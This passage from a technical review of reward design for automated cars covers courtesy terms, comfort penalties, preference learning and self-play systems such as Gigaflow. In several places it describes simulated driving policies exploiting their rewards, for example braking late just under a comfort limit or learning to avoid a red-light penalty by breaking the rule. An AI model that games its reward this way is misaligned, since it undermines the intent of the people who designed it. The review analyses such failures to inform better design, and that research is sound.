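In another of the Berkeley simulations, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A selfish car pulled out and made the oncoming human driver brake, while a courteous one waited. The researchers then added a third vehicle behind the automated car but did not extend the car's courtesy to that vehicle. With a large enough λ, the automated car reversed to block the third vehicle until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads, and say that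 being courteous to many people at once needs further work.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train automated cars to choose routes through a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany. The reward subtracts the car's own travel time and a weighted sum of the delays it causes to all other vehicles, which the researchers measured by rerunning the simulation without that car. When 40% of the traffic was automated, selfish routing lengthened other vehicles' journeys by 1.7%, and the social reward reduced the increase to 1.1%. The automated cars also arrived sooner than under selfish routing. A heavier social weight could help human drivers further, but it could also slow the automated cars and traffic as a whole.

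The method requires a lot of computation, since training 400 cars for 10,000 simulated days would take four million extra simulation runs. It also measures courtesy by travel time, but a driver who brakes hard for a car cutting in may lose less than a second and still be furious.

### Learning the other driver's cost from recordings

To put a number on hard braking, designers can turn to inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that drivers choose cheaper trajectories more often:

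probability of a trajectory ∝ e^(−cost)

A trajectory whose cost is one unit higher is therefore about 2.7 times less likely. Software adjusts the weights in the cost until the recorded trajectories are as likely as possible compared with the alternatives.

A companion paper, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to do this for the driver affected by a merge. It uses 134 merges from a slip road in NGSIM, a dataset of vehicle movements that cameras on buildings recorded beside Interstate 80 in California. The researchers first learned a cost function for drivers who let a merging car in, with weights on speed, acceleration, jerk, distance to other vehicles and position behind the merging car. They then used it to work out how much each merge inconvenienced the driver behind, compared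 with a baseline driver obeying a standard formula for following the car ahead.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars*, a paper from Berkeley, uses 153 lane changes from the NGSIM dataset, 100 for learning and 53 for testing. It fits one cost function with a courtesy term and one without. On the test cases, the version with courtesy produced trajectories that were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. The paper concludes that people are probably trying to be courteous.

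Courtesy may not fully explain the smoother merges. Relative to the weight on reaching the new lane, adding the courtesy term raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000 and lowered the weight on speed from 20,800 to 196, so the heavier penalty on jerk may account for much of the smoothness. Leaving space also protects the merging driver from being hit from behind, and we cannot tell from the recordings whether drivers did it out of courtesy or caution.

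Even a perfect estimate would only show how courteous drivers are, which may differ from how courteous designers want cars to be. Sun and colleagues raise this problem and call the weight difficult to set. They suggest that designers could make cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board. Passengers might accept such courtesy while on board too. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users.

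### Courtesy as leaving other people's plans alone

Two years later an overlapping team replaced the other driver's cost with a comparison of probabilities. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, asked how far the automated car changes what the other driver is likely to do:

courtesy reward = e^(−D), where D = Σ P₀ × ln(P₀ / P₁)

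P₀ is the probability of each possible response without the automated car, P₁ is its probability with the car present, and the sum is over all responses. For example, a driver alone on a roundabout might have an 80% chance of holding their speed and a 20% chance of slowing. If the automated car leaves those chances unchanged, D is 0 and the reward is 1. If it makes both responses equally likely, the reward falls to 0.82, and if it reverses the chances, the reward falls to 0.44.

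The 2018 formula penalises a change of plan only if it leaves the other driver worse off than the baseline, while the 2020 formula penalises any change, even a welcome one. The 2020 formula also always uses the car's absence as the baseline, which is the most generous of the options in the merge above.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on recorded encounters at an American roundabout, simulating the car that was about to enter. A car designed only to be courteous kept an average distance of 10.3 metres from the other vehicle, compared with 8.7 metres for a selfish one. The encounters were also slightly shorter, lasting 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. When the courteous car was already ahead, it sped up to leave more space behind it rather than giving way.

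Wang and colleagues also inferred from people's movements which motive dominated at each moment. At the roundabout with stop signs, courtesy dominated 49% of the time for drivers waiting to enter and 43% for those already circulating. At roundabouts with yield signs, the figure for entering drivers was 31% in the United States and 14% in Germany. The researchers attribute such differences to right of way and culture. But a stop sign makes drivers stop whether they are considerate or not, and a driver who leaves a roundabout quickly may be in a hurry rather than making room for others. The national comparison is based on one roundabout in each country and about 25 encounters at each.

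### Another driver's payoff as an angle

Social psychologists have their own measure of consideration, social value orientation. It is an angle expressing how much weight a person gives to another's payoff against their own:

utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

At φ (phi) = 0° a driver cares only about themselves, and at 90° only about the other person. *SocialTraj* (2025), a paper on predicting traffic, associates 0° with aggressively holding one's lane and an angle near 45° with courteous merging and yielding. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models congestion, also uses negative angles for competitive drivers.

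In the side-road merge, the automated car loses 4 points by making room and saves the other driver 8 seconds, so making room is the better choice when tan φ exceeds 4/8, which means φ is above about 27°. The formula needs no baseline and has no floor, so it counts the full benefit of a favour.

An automated car can also use the angle to predict what other people will do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) reduced errors in predicting human trajectories by 25% by accounting for social value orientation. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle groups different kinds of people together, such as selfish drivers and reckless ones who care little even about their own safety. It adds that drivers usually cannot tell where another vehicle is trying to go, so they cannot weigh the other driver's whole payoff.

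People's ratings suggest that courtesy also depends on seeming rational and decisive, which all these formulas leave out. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) asked participants after each trial whether the other car had been considerate of their goals. Less selfish cars were generally rated higher, but the car that served only the human's interests was rated worst. It had no preference about its own path and sometimes steered at random, and the paper suggests that people call drivers considerate only if they seem rational. Goto (2023), in *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?*, found that when a merging car was running out of lane, prompt and decisive action built trust and hesitation reduced it. A hesitant car may impose little measurable cost on other drivers and still leave them unsure what it will do.

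### Three principles from 3,456 crossings

Predictability is central to *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which a Tsinghua University team posted in July 2026. In the study, 96 adults played a simple computer game in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that crossed. Players could only speed up or slow down, and a game lasted about six seconds. Participants came in groups of three, with a software opponent as the fourth player so that nobody knew whom they were facing. This produced 3,456 games between humans.

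| Event | Effect on a player's score |
|---|---|
| Start of the game | 50 points |
| Speeding up or slowing down | −16.7 points per second, up to 50 in total |
| Crossing first | +50 |
| Collision | Score becomes −100 (vehicle) or −150 (pedestrian) |

A pair earned the maximum of 150 points if neither changed speed and they did not collide. The researchers sorted the games by combined score and identified three principles that distinguished the best games from the rest.

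Outcome predictability means that both players can tell early on who will cross first. A neural network trained on the games estimated the chances of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the researchers calculated the entropy:

h = −Σ p × log₂ p

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. A total below 5.27 over a game marked good coordination. But making other people predictable is not always polite. Wang and colleagues had simulated a car whose only objective was to be certain of the other driver's next move, and it chased or blocked the other car to limit that driver's options.

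Value alignment uses social value orientation. In the best games the two players' angles added up to about 90°, with one pressing ahead and the other yielding. A sum well below 90° meant that both were racing, and a sum well above it that both were holding back. The researchers calculated the angles from movement alone, comparing the other player's average speed with the player's own average and current speeds. The averages cancel when the tangents of the two angles are multiplied:

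tan θ₁ × tan θ₂ = e^(2m − v₁ − v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the players' current speeds, scaled to allow for the difference between walking and driving, and m is the typical speed. The angles add up to 90° when the product is 1, which happens when v₁ + v₂ = 2m. Whether the sum is above or below 90° therefore depends only on whether the players' combined speed is lower or higher than usual. The sum is useful for warning of a stand-off or a crash, but it is weak evidence of either player's values.

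Advantage awareness means that the player with the better position or higher speed tends to go first. The unequal collision penalties also affected who went first, and the vehicle was more likely to cross first from the same starting conditions.

### Language models in the game

Yang and colleagues then had five small language models play the game, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. They picked 6,924 moments from the human games and let a model take over one player for two seconds while the opponent repeated its recorded movements. The neural network estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first.

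When the prompt contained only the rules, three models ran a higher risk of collision than the humans without crossing first more often. A fourth crossed first more often than the humans but at greater risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but yielded too often. Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move barely helped. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer, but they crossed first less often. When the prompt contained the three principles, three models fell below the human collision risk while crossing first about as often as people did. However, the models with this prompt also received the entropy and both players' angles at every step, which the others did not, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information.

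Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Another 24 people played against these networks. Pairs of a human and the agent with the three principles had a combined score nearly four times that of pairs with the rules-only agent, and 43% higher than that of pairs of humans. The human partners averaged 68 points, their best result with any of the agents.

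In the paper's supplement, people averaged about 41 points against each other, or 83 a pair, so a 43% advantage means the new pairs earned about 119. A collision lowers a pair's score by 300 to 400 points compared with a safe crossing, so avoiding 9 to 12 more collisions in every 100 games would account for the whole difference. The agent made averse only to collisions also beat the human pairs, by about 28%. Most of the advantage over humans therefore did not require social principles, which raised the score by a further 12%.

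### Can rewards and demonstrations carry a norm?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the norms behind good coordination cannot be recovered from imitation or task rewards alone, and that designers have to represent them explicitly. But a reward function can encode the norms once someone has worked them out, as an experiment in the paper's supplement shows. The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first agent's reward was based on its own progress, score and collision risk. The second also lost reward for high entropy and for angles that did not add up to 90°, and gained it when the two players' combined prospects improved. The second agent's estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05, against 0.15 for the first, and it had the highest scores of the ten policies in a simulated tournament.

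It is harder to say which part of the reward caused the difference between the agents, because the second agent's reward also had twice the weight on collision risk, less weight on progress, and no separate term for advantage awareness. The first agent's low combined scores are unsurprising, since its reward gave no weight to the other player's points. They show that a selfish reward produces selfish play, as Sun and colleagues argued in 2018.

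The evidence on demonstrations comes from four small networks that the researchers trained to copy human decisions. None matched the agent with the three principles. The network that learned only from the best games did worse than those that also saw poorer ones, probably because it never saw players recover from a bad start. This common weakness of behavioural cloning does not show that the recordings lack the norm, because Yang and colleagues extracted their principles from the same recordings, with the help of the scores. The 2026 study that combined a +1/−1 reward with thirty minutes of human driving also produced considerate behaviour without a courtesy term.

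The game is the larger obstacle to applying the result to roads. Players had two keys, no eye contact and no traffic behind them, and the researchers paid them according to their rank. Success meant points under a published scoring rule, and nobody reported whether the other player had seemed considerate. The scoring also reverses a common intuition about courtesy. A collision took 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian, so the prompt encouraged the vehicle to be more assertive and the pedestrian to yield. On a street, most people would consider it bullying for a driver to push ahead because the pedestrian had more to lose.

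## Passenger comfort: fixed limits and learned preferences

A comfort term, unlike a courtesy term, needs only the car's own motion, usually its acceleration and jerk. Some designers penalise all jerk according to its square, so that gentle manoeuvres cost little and harsh ones a great deal:

r_comfort = −w × j²

Here j is jerk and w is the comfort weight. Other designers set a limit on acceleration, braking or jerk and subtract a fixed amount for every step in which the car exceeds it. The PDM Score, a benchmark metric for simulated driving, uses such limits and gives comfort 2 of the 12 points in its weighted average.

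### Where the limits come from

Researchers can look for such limits by moving people and asking how it felt. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) put 23 people in a moving simulator and gave them short pushes, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of 0.5 to 15 m/s³. They compared the participants' reported discomfort with the predictions of ISO 2631, an international standard on vibration and shock. The standard's vibration model fitted the data poorly, but its shock model, which emphasises acceleration, fitted reasonably well. De Winkel and colleagues then built their own models from acceleration, jerk and the direction of the push, which suggests that a single limit on jerk leaves out much of what affects comfort.

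Bae and colleagues (2019) proposed another set of limits, with three profiles that allow increasingly harsh driving. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) explains where the profiles come from. The strictest is based on public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated passengers. The "aggressive" profile uses the extremes of observed human driving, which may be harsher than any passenger likes.

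### What the formulas miss

Suppose a designer sets the braking limit at 3 m/s² and subtracts 1 point for every tenth of a second that the car brakes harder than that. Another designer sets no limit and subtracts the square of the acceleration for every second of braking. The table compares two ways of stopping from 52 km/h at a red light with a brief emergency brake.

| Braking | Penalty with a limit | Penalty on the square |
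|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m/s² for 5 seconds, to stop at the light | 0 | −42 |
| 1.5 m/s² for 9.7 seconds, to stop at the light | 0 | −22 |
| 6 m/s² for 1 second, because a child steps out | −10 | −36 |

The 3 m/s² limit penalizes only the braking for the child, which any passenger would have wanted, and neither of the stops at the light. If the reward also favours progress, the policy will learn to brake late and stay just under the limit, because that gets it to the light about two seconds sooner. Penalizing squared acceleration instead makes the harsher stop at the light score worse than the gentler one, but it still penalizes braking for the child nearly as much as the harsher stop.

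Neither formula includes the reason for braking. Passengers who see the child will forgive the jolt but may not forgive the same jolt for a plastic bag. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some passengers in driverless taxis have already experienced sudden stops.

In at least some of the comparisons by de Winkel and colleagues, longer pushes caused less discomfort, so long braking is not necessarily worse than short braking. A simple limit cannot represent an effect of duration in either direction, because every moment below the limit scores zero.

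A penalty on jerk has a different gap, because it ignores how long hard braking presses the passenger against the seat belt. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) subtracts the square of the jerk from the reward when a passenger asks for a comfortable ride. Its simulated car changes speed once a second, by up to 3 m/s. Going straight to full braking produces a jerk of 3 m/s³ and a penalty of 9 points, and releasing the brake all at once adds another 9. The total is 18 whether the braking lasts two seconds or six, because jerk is zero while the deceleration stays constant. Braking and releasing in steps of 1 m/s² reduces the total to 6, so the formula encourages smooth braking but not shorter braking.

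### A price or a prohibition

A comfort penalty subtracts reward for harsh driving, so the car will still brake or swerve hard when the alternative would lose more reward. If a hard brake loses 10 points and a crash loses 1,000, braking hard is worthwhile only when it cuts the chance of a crash by more than one percentage point. Many people would probably brake hard for a ball rolling into the road even if doing so reduced the risk by less than that.

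Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that a reward penalty cannot reliably define which manoeuvres are unacceptable. Their software instead calculates, every tenth of a second, which combinations of acceleration and steering would keep the car within the comfort limits, and limits the policy to those. They trained policies on 80,000 traffic scenes from recordings published by Waymo and tested them on another 10,000, each about nine seconds long. The policy drove all the vehicles in a scene.

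| Limits on the car | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive profile | 96.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Normal profile | 92.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Without limits, the cars exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits in well over a quarter of their steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that good safety figures in such simulators partly reflect last-second swerves that no passenger would accept. They say that enforcing the aggressive limits reduced performance only slightly, which is a fair description of the share of cars that reached their goals. But collisions more than tripled, and a passenger might well accept one violent swerve to avoid a crash. A designer can loosen the limits, but that also allows harsher driving when there is no emergency.

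The limits did not make the driving gentle either. Under the aggressive profile, the cars spent about 74% of their steps accelerating or braking harder than the normal profile allows. The reward terms the paper lists cover events such as collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so they did not reward the policy for staying well inside the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest combining limits that rule out unacceptable driving with a reward that selects a style from what remains. The designer still has to know which style people prefer.

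### Learning comfort from the way people drive

One way to find out is inverse reinforcement learning, which Sun and colleagues used to estimate courtesy. Stated formally, the method looks for a reward under which no other policy beats the recorded driving:

average return of the recorded drivers ≥ average return of any other policy

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft, points out that infinitely many rewards satisfy this condition. Even a reward of zero for every drive satisfies it, because all drives then tie for best. Researchers usually narrow the choice with the same exponential rule as Sun and colleagues, which assumes that drivers take higher-reward trajectories more often.

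The method normally assumes that everyone in the recordings wants the same thing. Koev notes that when calm and aggressive drivers are mixed together, the learned reward tends to become an arbitrary average or to favour one group. Comfort is harder still to learn this way, because the reward is meant for passengers and the recordings show how people behave as drivers.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

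*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of whether that difference matters. Fifteen students drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile course with motorway and city sections. At a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car repeated parts of the course in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. None of them knew that one of the styles was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the wobbles in the driving, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy braking.

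The students rated each style on four tasks, two with motorway lane changes and two with turns at traffic lights. The researchers scored every style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at the junction. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task.

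Participants did not realise this. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own correctly. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant complained about a lane change in their own driving, saying "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

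This complicates learning comfort from demonstrations or from people's descriptions of their own taste. Still, the evidence is thin. Twelve of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the statistical test treated about 60 ratings from the 15 students as independent. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on the first lane change the students on average preferred driving more aggressive than their own. The simulator also didn't move, so they could judge gaps and speeds on the screen but felt none of the jolts that a comfort penalty measures. The experiment is therefore better evidence about feeling safe than about physical comfort.

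Some developers still make the assumption that Basu and colleagues questioned. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that people would expect an automated car to closely resemble their own driving habits. The system places each user on a continuous scale of driving style and uses rules to compare many of the examples, so people have fewer to judge.

### Learning from comparisons

If people cannot demonstrate the ride they want, they can still say which of two rides they prefer. A pairwise preference is a judgement of this kind, and the usual way to turn it into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. It applies the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning to a choice between two trajectories, A and B:

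probability of preferring A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R is the total reward for a trajectory. Suppose trajectory A brakes early for a queue and has a total of −2, while trajectory B brakes late and has −3. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a passenger will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%.

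Training adjusts the reward to make people's answers more probable. If the passenger prefers A, as predicted, the gap between the totals grows a little. If the passenger prefers B, the gap shrinks, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong because that answer had a lower predicted probability (0.27 against 0.73).

The model uses only the totals, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. Imagine that B lasts three seconds. The car closes in on the queue in the first second, holds its speed in the second and brakes hard in the third. Two reward functions could both produce the total of −3:

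| Reward function | Closing in | Holding speed | Braking hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes harsh braking | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Dislikes small gaps | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The passenger's answer fits both rewards equally well, but they would train cars to drive differently. The first car might follow closely as long as it could brake smoothly, while the second would keep a larger gap. The passenger's reaction to a clip with a small gap and no hard braking could show which reward better matches their preference.

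More comparisons do not always improve the learned reward. If both clips in every pair last ten seconds, adding 0.1 to the reward for each of their 100 steps raises both totals by 10 and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But drives differ in length during training. A drive that takes a minute longer would gain 60 points, so the car would learn to dawdle. Subtracting 0.1 from each step would encourage shorter drives and could even make an early crash score higher than finishing the drive, much as in the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

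Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the many reward functions that fit the answers by penalising rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. This choice reflects the researchers' own preference for small, smooth rewards. They then add the learned reward to a task reward, with a hand-set weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Learning from people replaces the weights inside the comfort term, but a designer still has to decide how much comfort matters relative to everything else.

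### Choosing which rides to compare

Each answer reveals only which of two rides someone prefers, so learning this way can take many questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to need fewer. The reward was a weighted sum of five features, and the software began by treating all combinations of weights as equally likely. Each answer made some combinations less likely. The software then generated the next pair of trajectories, including another car's position and movements, to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible whichever way the person answered.

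In practice this means asking questions whose answers are hard to predict. If nearly all the remaining combinations favour A, learning that the person prefers A rules out almost none of them, whereas if they divide evenly, either answer rules out about half. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula would make two identical trajectories an ideal question, because the predicted probability of choosing either one is exactly 50%. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, replaces it with a simpler formula under which comparing identical trajectories rules out nothing.

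With a simulated user whose true weights the researchers knew, the method came close to those weights after 200 questions. It learned significantly better than a version that did not optimise its questions and one that searched a ready-made list. Real participants then answered ten questions each. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights, but most participants had very similar learned weights. Sadigh acknowledges that this does not show people can use the method to personalise a car, and blames the features and the simulator.

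The features are a plausible cause because they covered the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car, but not acceleration or jerk. Even if a participant who hated sharp braking had shown it in every answer, the reward could not have represented that preference. Each participant also started from the same reference weights, and ten answers may not be enough to shift them very far.

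Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed combining demonstrations with comparisons, since good demonstrations are hard to obtain and comparisons alone are inefficient. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) applies a similar approach to cars. It uses recorded human driving as an easily obtained first approximation of what a passenger wants, then corrects it with comparisons. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that people's driving is related to their preferences but does not match them, though the 2026 paper tested its method on a simulated passenger.

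### Reasons and requests

People can also say why they prefer a ride. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about individual features to the comparisons. In a laboratory study, participants preferred the driving style learned this way to one learned from comparisons alone. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons in which people could tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and trained a network to predict both the choice and the reasons. In principle, this addresses the problem in the table above, because a passenger who ticks "smoothness" identifies which second of the ride was at fault.

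The test used a simulated off-road robot steering around obstacles. Adding the learned reward raised the share of successful runs from 67.5% to 77.5%. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole learned reward, so it does not show how much the reasons contributed. People also have to choose reasons from a list written in advance, and a passenger with a tacit objection may not find it there.

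Other systems let passengers change the reward by asking. In the simulation by Braoui and colleagues, a language model sorts spoken requests into "fast", "comfort" and "stop". The car switches between policies trained with different rewards, and gives an explanation when safety prevents it from carrying out a request. The comfort reward halves the weights on speed and on keeping an efficient gap, and adds the jerk penalty.

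However, the reward peaks at the same gap in both modes, about 1.3 seconds behind the vehicle in front, which the formula takes from recordings of human car-following. A nervous passenger who asks for comfort will get smoother braking, but the reward gives the car no reason to leave a larger gap. The researchers also tried penalising the car for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light. It either stopped too early or, when the distance was shorter, learned to avoid the penalty and break the rule.

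*Drive My Way* (2026) translates a passenger's instruction and the traffic situation into new weights, a preferred speed and new comfort limits. This fits evidence from Basu and colleagues that preferences change with the task. It also moves the tacit judgement into the translation, because somebody has to decide what acceleration limit, in m/s², "take it easy" implies on a wet roundabout.

### Whose comfort?

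A reward learned from many people can hide their disagreements. Suppose 70% of passengers always prefer early braking and 30% always prefer late braking. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives early braking a reward that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every passenger were unsure and chose early braking seven times in ten. In both cases a car that maximises the reward always brakes early, but in the first case 30% of passengers get the braking they like less at every stop.

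Separate rewards for each passenger avoid this, but the formula must suit each person. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts a car's weights to individual passengers, using predictions of motion sickness and signs of emotion. In tests, the average emotional response improved for seven of nine simulated passengers. The paper acknowledges that a weighted sum can poorly represent people whose comfort depends on a threshold, such as those who feel fine up to a point and then suddenly feel ill. A limit set for each of these people may describe their discomfort better than a smooth penalty. But two people sharing a car may have different limits, and Braoui and colleagues' policies accept only one request at a time.

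In Koev's thesis, the designer selects an attitude to other road users instead of leaving it to the data, and an added term pulls the learned reward towards that attitude. A regulator can then at least see what the designer chose. A comfort term has no such setting, because it measures only the car's own motion. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues tightened their limits from the aggressive to the normal profile, the ride became gentler, but the share of cars that collided rose from 1.65% to 2.27%. On a real road, some of those collisions would injure people outside the car, who don't benefit from its smoother ride.

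## Cars trained on many hand-tuned reward terms

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, describes Gigaflow, one of the largest published attempts to train a car on a complete reward rather than only on parts such as courtesy and comfort. Gigaflow is the name of both the simulator and the policy the team trained in it.

The simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on one of eight synthetic maps. Copies of a single policy control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, the copies drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. The researchers trained the policy without recordings of human drivers.

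### Ten terms and a random temperament

The reward has ten terms, though the researchers call it minimalistic. The car earns 1 point for reaching a goal. It loses points for colliding, leaving the road, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and exceeding limits on acceleration (3 m/s²) or jerk (5 m/s³). Two terms encourage it to stay near the middle of its lane and point the right way. It earns a little for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s and loses a little as time passes, except when it is stationary, so that it will wait at junctions. The lane and speed terms are the kind of reward shaping that Knox and colleagues warned about.

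The researchers chose a range for most of the weights. At the start of each drive, the simulator gives every road user its own random values from these ranges. The table shows some of the ranges and the values the researchers later used to test safety.

| Setting | Range in training | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty (plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
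| Penalty for crossing a red stop line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for each step over a comfort limit | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Preferred position in the lane | Up to 0.5 m off centre | Centre |

A crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h) therefore takes 1 point from the most reckless driver, the same amount that reaching a goal earns, and 4 points from the most careful. The policy receives its own weights as an input and learns to drive differently for each combination. It cannot see other drivers' weights, so it has to allow for the possibility that an oncoming car has a low collision penalty. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. *SHRED* (2026), a later paper on self-play, points out that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the numbers fed into one shared network.

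Some weights affect the car's driving much more than others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy with 200 random sets of weights and grouped the resulting trajectories by similarity. The preferred position in the lane explained most of the variation. The comfort weight came fourth, and the collision weight was not among the top six, perhaps because the policy had little to gain by risking a collision in most test scenes.

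Since the weights are inputs to the policy, a designer can change the driving style without retraining. The researchers suggest adjusting them until the policy drives like an ideal recorded driver. Trial and error then takes much less effort, though somebody still has to recognise the ideal driver.

Discounting caused a problem that the random weights did not solve. With the researchers' settings (γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds), waiting ten seconds reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 18%. If four goals lay just beyond a red light, the two waits would reduce their total value by about 0.13 and 0.73 points. A driver penalised 0.5 points for crossing the line would wait at the short light and run the long one. The researchers therefore kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. They report that the trained policy also waits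 at much longer lights. It must have generalised this behaviour from the short lights, since the reward would favour running some of the long ones.

### Three million kilometres among careful copies

Without further training, Gigaflow beat the best earlier specialist on each of three driving benchmarks. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA; 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, which starts from recorded city traffic; and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings. In 44,097 Waymax scenes it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault.

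These benchmarks define good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A policy that does well on all three benchmarks has at least not specialised in one definition, but none of them measures courtesy.

Gigaflow's best-known result comes from a separate test in its own simulator. Fifty copies at a time drove with the safety-first weights and standard traffic lights, without the random disturbances to steering and speed. Each averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the researchers give one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

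Gigaflow's policy drove among careful copies of itself, while the human drivers shared the road with other humans, some of them drunk or looking at their phones. The figure shows that the policy hardly ever makes a mistake among drivers who behave as it does, but it gives little idea of how often the policy would crash in a real city.

The result also confirms that a break-even rate predicts crashes poorly. Under the safety-first weights, a crash at 50 km/h loses 4.4 points, so a car with a single goal would break even at one crash per 4.9 trips, ignoring the smaller terms. The trained cars crashed far less often, presumably because driving safely among careful copies of themselves added hardly any time to their trips.

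The cars learned some behaviour that looked considerate, although their reward had no courtesy term. During training they began to take turns merging. In one test, an obstruction closed every lane of a motorway but one. Early versions of the policy crashed, and later ones left the cars in the far lane stranded, but after about 90 million km of practice every car got through. Even a selfish driver has good reason to take turns when pushing in risks a crash or a jam. The test measured only whether each car got past, not whether a human driver would have found the order fair.

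Gigaflow's driving was only partly human-like. On a Waymo test that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, ahead of several models trained on recordings. The recordings score 0.72 and traffic in which nobody moves scores 0.50, so the useful range is narrow. In the Waymax scenes, Gigaflow covered 7% more distance than the human drivers.

### Rebuilding the system in Tartu

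In August 2026, a team at the University of Tartu in Estonia reported trying to build a similar system for Tartu, where they hope to run it on a real car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes in unusual detail what went wrong. The team used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each drive lasted 20 to 40 seconds in an area 200 metres square, with the policy controlling up to 32 vehicles. Pedestrians crossed the road along fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere.

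Their reward has eight terms. In the table, C is a weight drawn at random for each driver, v is speed in m/s, d is the distance in metres from the driver's preferred position in the lane, and α is the angle between the car and the lane, from 0° to 180°. Each step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Event | Points | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | none |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
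| Hitting the edge of the road | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
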